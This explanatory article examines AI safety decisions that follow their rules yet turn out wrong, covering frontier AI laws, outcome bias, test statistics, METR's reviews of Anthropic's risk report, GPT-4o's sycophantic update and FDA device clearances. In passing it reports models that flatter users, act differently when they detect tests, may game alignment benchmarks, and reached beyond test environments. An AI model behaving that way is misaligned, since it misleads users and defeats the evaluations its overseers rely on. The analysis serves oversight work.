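# AI safety decisions that follow the rules but turn out wrong

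## What is a rule-following but wrong safety decision?

A safety determination is a formal decision about whether an AI system is safe enough to release or use. Developers, auditors, certifiers and regulators all make them. A typical determination is based on tests of what the system can do (such as whether it can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network), a judgement about the safeguards around it, and a rule for turning both into a yes or a no. Other industries have long made similar decisions. Drug regulators approve medicines, rating agencies grade bonds and aviation authorities certify aircraft, and in each field people have followed their own rules faithfully and got the answer wrong.

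A rule-following but wrong safety decision has procedural legitimacy but lacks substantive correctness. A decision is procedurally legitimate if an authorised body reached it by known rules, with reasons and a record that others can check. It is substantively correct if what it determined about the system was true, however anyone reached it. A decision can have either quality without the other. For example, a coin toss can give the correct answer but has no procedural legitimacy.

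A safety determination can be false in either direction. A mistaken approval lets through a system that is less safe than the determination said, and a mistaken refusal blocks or delays a system that was safe enough under the standard applied. Both definitions judge a decision by its own standard. Suppose a developer's rules openly tolerate a one-in-a-hundred chance that a model will enable a serious cyberattack, and the developer releases a model that carries exactly that risk. The determination is true, and the many people who would call the release reckless would be disagreeing with the standard. Harm alone doesn't prove that an approval was mistaken either, since a true claim of low risk leaves room for some harm.

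### Cakes, trials and bets

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls classified procedures by whether a standard for the right result exists independently of the procedure and whether the procedure is guaranteed to meet that standard.

Rawls's first example is several people sharing a cake, where the fair division is an equal one. One person cuts the cake but must take the last slice, so a cutter who wants as much as possible makes the slices equal. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice because people know the right result in advance and have a method certain to produce it. He thought such cases were rare, if not impossible, when much is at stake.

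In a criminal trial, the correct outcome is to convict the defendant if and only if they committed the crime. This standard is independent of the trial itself, but nobody can write rules of evidence and procedure that always meet it. Rawls called this imperfect procedural justice. A court can run a fair trial, with honest witnesses and a careful jury, and still convict an innocent person. Rawls stressed that such a miscarriage can result from an unlucky combination of circumstances, without anyone being at fault.

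His third kind, pure procedural justice, has no standard for the right outcome apart from the procedure itself. If people freely place a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever each of them holds at the end is fair. Rawls added that the players must actually play, so nobody can defend a distribution of cash by pointing out that a fair game might have produced it.

A safety assessment, like a trial, can follow its procedure and still be wrong by an outside standard. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is an example of such a standard. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must take one of three forms: expert-level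 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of its developer or user. Whether a model can give that kind of help with a weapon depends on the model and the people who might use it, not on whether a committee followed its procedure.

No known procedure can establish with certainty whether an AI system is safe. Testers try a finite number of prompts, and users will try millions more. Some models behave differently when they detect a test. Developers also update models or connect them to new tools after the assessment. A safety decision is therefore partly a forecast, unlike the verdict in a court trial, which concerns something that has already happened.

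For narrow properties, better science could perhaps make a safety procedure guarantee the right result, as the cake method does and a trial does not. Engineers can already prove mathematically that some small programs never exceed a memory limit. But someone still has to choose which property to prove, and staying within a memory limit is very different from refusing to help a poisoner. The cake method also works because a person who cuts unevenly gets the smaller piece, whereas when a developer misjudges a model, much of the harm falls on strangers.

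Safety assessment seems at least partly like the bets, because experts can't look up how much risk a society should accept from AI, and a fair public process may be the best way to decide. But this applies only to choosing a standard. Once a standard exists, a particular model either meets it or doesn't, and the process can get that wrong. People can easily confuse the two questions and treat a complete file as though it made the model safe.

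### Four ways a decision can turn out

A decision's process and result can each be good or bad, so there are four combinations. A process counts as good here if it followed rules that were reasonable given what people knew at the time.

| | Right result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | A developer runs thorough weapons tests and releases a model that gives no dangerous help. | A developer runs the same tests, but users draw out dangerous help by a method no tester knew. |
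| **Unsound process** | A developer skips the tests to meet a launch date, and the model happens to lack the ability. | A developer skips the tests, and the model gives a user working instructions. |

A refusal can also belong at the top right of the table, as when a regulator properly applies its rules and holds back a good scan-reading tool because of a chance run of poor trial results. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o seems at first to belong there too, because it passed the company's release checks but then flattered users so badly that OpenAI withdrew it. European lawmakers expected such cases, and Article 82 of the EU AI Act lets authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

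The bottom left gets less attention because few people investigate a success. The evaluation group METR described something close to it in October 2026, when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the company's models was low but found the company's case for that conclusion inadequate.

Following the rules does not guarantee a sound process, because an assessor can apply a poor checklist perfectly. When an assessor follows the rules and still makes a wrong decision, the cause may be bad luck or flawed rules, and the two need different fixes.

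Fraud and rule-breaking are different from a wrong decision that followed the rules. When a developer invents test results, or tells an auditor that it ran tests it skipped, the usual remedy is to find out who did it, punish them and enforce the existing rules more strictly. That doesn't help when everyone followed the rules, because more inspectors with the same checklist would have approved the same system. To correct the error, somebody has to change the tests, the standard or the decision itself, and it is much less clear whom to blame. Both problems sometimes occur in the same case. A certifier deceived by a manufacturer may have followed every rule while the manufacturer broke several, which raises the question of whether following the certifier's rules should have exposed the lie.

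SB 53 makes roughly this distinction. It forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that honestly and reasonably calls a model safe, and is wrong, has not broken that rule.

### Who decides in late 2026

For the most capable general-purpose models, the developer decides whether to release them under its own safety framework, a published set of rules for testing its models and deciding which safeguards they need. Outside auditors and evaluators may examine the model or the company's reasoning. Government testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with the companies, but they do not issue licences or decide whether a model is released.

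Narrower products face stricter checks before sale than general models do. In the United States, a company generally needs the Food and Drug Administration's authorisation to sell software that diagnoses disease from medical scans. In the European Union, many products must pass a conformity assessment, a check against set requirements, before they go on sale. Sometimes the maker does the checking, but for riskier products the law requires a notified body, an organisation that an EU government has designated for the task. It is a little odd that a program that reads X-rays may need an outsider's permission to reach the market, while a general model that can discuss X-rays, write malware and explain virology does not.

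California was the first of three American states to pass a law on developers' safety decisions. The law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects. One is the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but each company chooses its own thresholds. Companies do not need official approval to release a model, but when they release one they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, which may be not at all.

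California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report a serious incident or breaches its own framework. These violations do not include releasing a model that proves dangerous. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of a breach by promising less in its framework. The law partly limits this by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public can see any weakening.

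*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the design. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to devise their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. The alternative, on this view, is to fix detailed rules now that may soon be out of date as the technology changes. That is a fair argument for gathering evidence before setting standards, but for now the law mostly holds companies to standards they set themselves.

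The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its duties largely match California's, and it sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. One provision resembles a licence, because no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and the Act does not make filing depend on any finding about the model. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can require additional information and make further rules, so filing may later involve more than it does now.

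Neither state requires an outside audit. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois does require an annual independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the notable difference between the Illinois act, signed on 6 July 2026, and the two laws it was modeled on. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, but its framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

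The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. These are sensible protections for an honest audit, but none of these provisions obliges the auditor to state whether a model is safe. An auditor could therefore truthfully sign a clean report on a company whose model caused a disaster the following week.

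The EU AI Act is also binding, but its main safety checks do not apply yet. Under an amendment in force since July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the *National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, where the maker can usually do its own conformity assessment. The later date is for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, where notified bodies do most of their work. Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, but again they need no one's approval before release.

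President Trump signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and an internal team that checks those controls. An independent outside auditor should assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems found. The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems. This clause followed disclosures by three signatories that models had reached beyond their test environments.

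The accord's auditor is meant to check whether controls work, which is closer to the question of safety than whether a company complied, as the auditor in Illinois checks. But nobody can compel the accord's audit. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Associated Press noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies already took some of the steps or had already promised to. The engineer Shri Narayanan told the agency that the accord balances regulation against the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers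 would reduce the harm. The accord leaves open whether its steps will become law "over time".

It got deadlines on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Under the White House's terms, reported by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to hold the first board-committee review by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

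## How can anyone tell a wrong decision from bad luck?

When an approved AI system appears to have hurt someone, an investigator has to ask whether the system caused the harm, whether the assessor's estimate of the risk was wrong, and whether that estimate was unreasonable given the evidence available at the time. Answering yes to one question does not settle the next. Suppose a certifier estimates a 1% chance that a hospital's AI agent will delete patient records, and the agent deletes them. The estimate may have been correct, since events with a 1% chance sometimes happen. It may have been wrong but reasonable, if the true chance was 20% because of a fault that no test at the time could have revealed. Or the fault may have been plain in test logs that nobody at the certifier read, which would make the estimate unreasonable.

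An assessor can also discover that an estimate was wrong even if no accident has happened. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The earlier rating was therefore too favourable, but whether it was also unreasonable depends on how hard the gap was to find.

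### Outcome bias

Once people know how a decision turned out, they tend to judge it by its result, even when the result gives them no new information about the decision. This is called outcome bias. It differs from hindsight bias, in which people who know the result overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) isolated outcome bias in five experiments by telling participants everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, including the odds.

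In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to operate. Participants rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points, although in 46% of the comparisons people gave both versions the same rating. The experimenters asked the last eight participants whether the outcome should have counted. One was unsure, and seven said no, even though all seven had shown the bias.

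The second experiment had 41 participants and a wider rating scale, from −30 to 30. Good outcomes raised ratings by about 5 points for physicians' decisions to operate, 4 for patients' own decisions and 3.5 for decisions about diagnostic tests. Baron and Hershey suspected that a death draws people's attention to the arguments against operating. They found some support for this in the physicians' cases but none in the others, so attention can explain only part of the effect.

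Participants might still suspect that a doctor knew more than the story revealed, so the third experiment asked 40 people to judge gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing. They also cared about what would have happened otherwise. When the man took the certain $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. People judging AI decisions can seldom tell what would have happened otherwise, because a refused system never goes into use.

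In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey used only ratings from people who said that outcomes should not matter. The bias was smaller but still there, and it also affected predictions of the physician's future competence.

In the fifth study, the bias favoured the worse decision-maker. Each of 111 students in a class on decision making imagined that a classmate was choosing card decks for them both, with a red card winning each of them $20. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In two versions, the classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made sense after a loss, because a black card suggested that the unknown deck was short of red ones, but it made less sense after a win. Yet when the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate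 lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered repeat of Baron and Hershey's first experiment with 692 people recruited online. Outcomes again affected the ratings. The finding seems solid, but it comes from invented cases in which the judge knew everything, as real investigators rarely do. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is fair evidence when the judge cannot see what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. Both conditions are common in AI safety, where developers hold evidence that outsiders cannot see and earn money from releases. Results can also teach people the odds when similar decisions recur. Ignoring outcomes altogether would therefore be a mistake, and simple probability shows how much weight to give them.

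### How much a track record can reveal

Suppose a certifier says that 1% of the systems it approves will fail, and it has approved 50. If the claim is true and failures are independent, the chance that none of the 50 fails is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 40%, so a single failure would not be surprising. Three or more would occur only about 1.4% of the time, so a certifier with three failures has either been very unlucky or given too low a figure.

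The 1.4% is the chance that a single certifier who approves 50 systems, each with a true failure rate of 1%, will have three or more failures. If 100 certifiers each approve 50 such systems, one or two will probably have that many by luck alone. A regulator who searches for the worst record will therefore probably find one this bad, even if no certifier made worse decisions than the others.

People usually want to know whether this certifier is any good, and Bayes' rule answers that more directly. It updates a belief according to how probable the new evidence would be under each possibility. Suppose 90% of certifiers are careful and 1% of the systems they approve fail, while the other 10% are careless and 10% of the systems they approve fail. Among 1,000 certifiers who have each approved one system, the 900 careful ones will have about nine failures and the 100 careless ones about ten. Only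 nine of the 19 certifiers with a failure are careful, so one failure lowers the chance that a certifier is careful from 90% to about 47%.

The number of successes matters as well:

| What is known about the certifier | Chance that it is careful |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% |
| One approval, which failed | 47% |
| 50 approvals, one failure | 99% |
| 50 approvals, three failures | 44% |

One failure in 50 systems is evidence that the certifier is careful, because we would expect five from a careless one. News coverage of an AI accident tends to report the failure and leave out the other 49 systems, and a reader who sees only the failure will think much worse of the certifier than the full record warrants.

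These figures depend on the assumed mix of certifiers and on the assumption that products fail independently. If many of the 50 products run on the same general-purpose model, one flaw in that model can make several of them fail together, so three failures may reflect only one mistake. The bigger difficulty for frontier AI is that developers make too few major release decisions to build up a record like this, and nobody wants to wait for catastrophes to learn how often they happen.

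### What clean tests can rule out

Developers can run far more tests than they make releases. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all come back clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that clean results leave plausible, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*.

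For example, if a model passes all 300 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. The model may never fail, but if it failed more than 1% of the time, there would be at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure in 300 tests.

Clean test results are useful for everyday faults but give very little comfort about rare and terrible ones. A million clean tests are still consistent with three failures per million uses, and at that rate a model that answers a billion prompts a day could fail 3,000 times daily. To support a claim of no more than one catastrophe in 100 million uses, testers would need 300 million clean tests in a row. They also can't stage most catastrophes, so they test for abilities that could contribute to one, such as explaining a difficult step in making a pathogen. Somebody then has to judge how likely that ability is to end in mass deaths, which no number of clean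 tests can settle.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one request are closer to one test than to a thousand, and attackers look for requests that testers did not try. Worse, if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even an unlimited number of clean results would only show how it behaves in tests. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. Ajeya Cotra of METR similarly writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that when a model does well on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught it to game them.

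### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

Tests alone cannot establish that catastrophe is unlikely, so a developer has to argue for it. In its August report, Anthropic argued that misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, was unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Others concern safeguards that would probably limit the harm if something did go wrong. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

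Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic had the right answer, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

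The reasons for a conclusion matter even to someone who accepts it, because they determine how long it will hold. If a model is safe because its developer has trained and monitored it well, a more capable successor might be safe too. But if it is safe because it lacks the ability to do much damage, the next model may not be, and the reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A company could therefore write much the same report about both models and be right only about the first.

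Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In Anthropic's favour, the company claimed only that the risk was low, not that it had confidently ruled out misalignment, and it published a list of ways it could be wrong.

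### An estimate just below the threshold

METR's November findings concerned another part of the same report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build their successors, people may have less time to find out whether each new model is dangerous, so Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this speedup. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's automation of the work is a plausible cause.

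In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with the private one, which METR also read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

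METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, said that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

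Nobody has traced any harm to the August estimate, and it is hard to say whether the estimate was wrong. Most of the METR team judged that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Brinsa notes that 1.3 times or three times the old pace would not have surprised them. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also had data from newer models that did not exist, or had barely been tested, when Anthropic wrote its August report. Judging the company by that later evidence would be unfair in the same way as outcome bias.

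It is easier to judge whether the estimate was reasonable, because the private report records what Anthropic believed at the time. Its central figure was below two, so the public sentence was defensible as a best guess. But that sentence left out the uncertainty, which was the most important part because the estimate was so close to a threshold. Outsiders could hardly have worked out the uncertainty themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. That argument is untenable once the internal models are included.

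Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". In early November the company said in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Four days earlier, Cotra had argued that the company had already crossed the threshold. She was giving a personal view and had not worked on METR's investigation.

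The main remaining disagreement is over who may see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing methods for faster AI research could itself increase the danger. But Cotra had warned in September that companies' safety claims were too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that outsiders need the underlying evidence partly to judge the evaluators too. METR acknowledged that the redactions force readers to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

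## How have AI systems passed their checks and then caused harm?

A system can pass its checks and still do harm because nobody tested for that harm, the law requires less than users assume, the maker changed the product after approval, or an audit covered only part of the problem. Each has happened with an AI product, though the evidence of harm varies widely. OpenAI admitted that releasing a flattering chatbot was a mistake. The company that owns a surgical system denies that the system contributed to two patients' strokes. The case against New York's hiring audits is based mostly on what auditors weren't required to examine.

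### A chatbot that users liked too much

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when that was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It acknowledges that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but does not identify anyone who was harmed.

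The update had gone through the usual checks. OpenAI ran it on test questions covering maths, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked to it, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Safety tests, which can block a launch, mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do, but also the model's answers on subjects such as suicide. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

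The test scores were generally good and users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Testers were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the launch tests measured. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of the test scores and user response, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

The fault probably began in training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In this update, the score also took into account whether users had given ChatGPT's answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. But OpenAI also measured thumbs-up ratings in its user trials. A model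 that had learned to flatter users would tend to get better ratings, so the fault could easily improve the results of the trials that needed to detect it.

More testing of the same kind would not have helped, because nobody was testing for flattery. When a model passes many tests, the results put an upper limit on how often it fails, but only in the ways that testers check for. Even a test for the right harm can miss it, because models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

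OpenAI seems to have followed its process, but the process omitted an obvious test, one for sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the launch checks. It is therefore hard to call the process sound, and bad luck explains only a little of this failure.

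Even in hindsight, it is hard to say whether OpenAI should have deferred to its testers. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about one that turned out fine. If they often did, letting such feelings stop a launch would have blocked good updates too. Still, OpenAI could have investigated their doubts with little effort by holding the update for a few days and asking them what felt wrong.

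OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it far more easily than a manufacturer can withdraw a car or a hip implant.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to consider blocking a launch over bad behaviour, including deception and unreliability. It also said it would sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The most useful promise was probably to block a launch based on qualitative signals even when user trials look good, because an experienced tester may notice a new kind of fault that a sycophancy test would miss.

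### Similar to a device already on sale

OpenAI followed rules it wrote itself. Medical device makers have to satisfy a government, but official clearance can mean less than patients might think.

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. The maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Roughly, the new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness. Makers can often show this with laboratory tests or stored scans, and they generally don't have to test the device on patients, as a drug company must with a new medicine.

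A 510(k) clearance can therefore be correct even if the device harms people, because the FDA is judging whether the device is similar enough to an older one. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) point out in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that the older device may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one, so a gap in the evidence can pass down a long chain of devices.

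The FDA had authorised about 1,600 AI devices by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for clinical trials of the 1,357 devices on the FDA's list by 5 December 2025, and found registered trials for 34 and posted results for 12. Only three devices had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

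These counts may be too low, because the researchers found registrations through links on the FDA's summary pages and could have missed unlinked trials. They also accept that a lack of published evidence does not prove that the FDA's oversight was poor. Accuracy on stored scans is evidence about how well a program designed to read scans works, even if it can't establish that patients live longer.

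Recalls are a rough test of whether thin evidence leads to problems. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, August 2025) matched 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database and linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recall events. Each pairing of a recall number with a device counted as one event, so a single fault could produce several. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events.

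Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance. The researchers put this share at about double that for recalls of 510(k) devices in general. Some of the difference could reflect how new AI devices are, since a product cleared in 2023 could not have had a late recall by November 2024. But recalls seem to come early even after allowing for this. A survival analysis by Lee and colleagues, which accounts for how long each device had been on sale, gives a 3.4% chance of a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five.

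Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. Validation could mean either a prospective trial or a test on existing data. If 3% of validated devices had a recall, this ratio would imply recalls for about 8% of devices without reported validation. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too soon, but big companies may also have more units in use and more staff looking for faults.

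The researchers relied on public validation reports, left out software updates not labelled as recalls, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency "is not able to confirm" the numbers. A recall also does not mean that the device hurt anyone or left the market, because the FDA uses the word for corrections such as software updates too.

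In June 2026, a second group of researchers examined 903 AI devices with a different statistical method. Makers had recalled 43 of them, as Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, report. The devices divide up as follows:

| Type of device | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
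| Without one | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one, which fits the earlier finding. But devices combining software and hardware were nearly six times as likely to be recalled as software alone. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, the advantage of a clinical study shrank. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, their model estimates a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without. The plausible ranges, about 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%, mostly overlap.

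Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so part of their 2.8 figure may be due to hardware faults rather than badly tested algorithms. *PROACTIVE-AI*, a model that predicts recalls, also weights the number of patients in clinical trials heavily, but its developers built it on Lee and colleagues' data, so it adds little independent support.

Stricter review doesn't guarantee few recalls either. More than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over a decade had serious recalls, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. High-risk devices generally face a tougher review than 510(k). A recall rate of 5% or 6% looks unremarkable next to theirs, but the comparison can't show which route works better because high-risk devices are also more dangerous when they fail.

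Makers could clearly satisfy the 510(k) rules without clinical evidence, and devices that lacked it have had more recalls. It is much less certain how much the missing evidence contributed to those recalls. This uncertainty weakens the case for requiring a trial of every device, although Lee and colleagues also suggest a milder remedy, clearances that expire without confirming data.

### A surgical system that changed after clearance

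The FDA clears a device as it is at one moment, but software companies keep changing their products. US rules generally require a new 510(k) application only for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the maker is the first to judge whether a change could do so.

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where the tips of their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021, when the system had been on the market for about three years, Acclarent, the Johnson & Johnson company that sold it, announced that it now used machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

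According to Reuters' February 2026 special report *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change. Since then, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, describing injuries to at least 10 people. In most of the injuries, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. In one reported case, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull.

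That is roughly nine times as many reports per year as before. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from these counts without knowing the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would not have changed.

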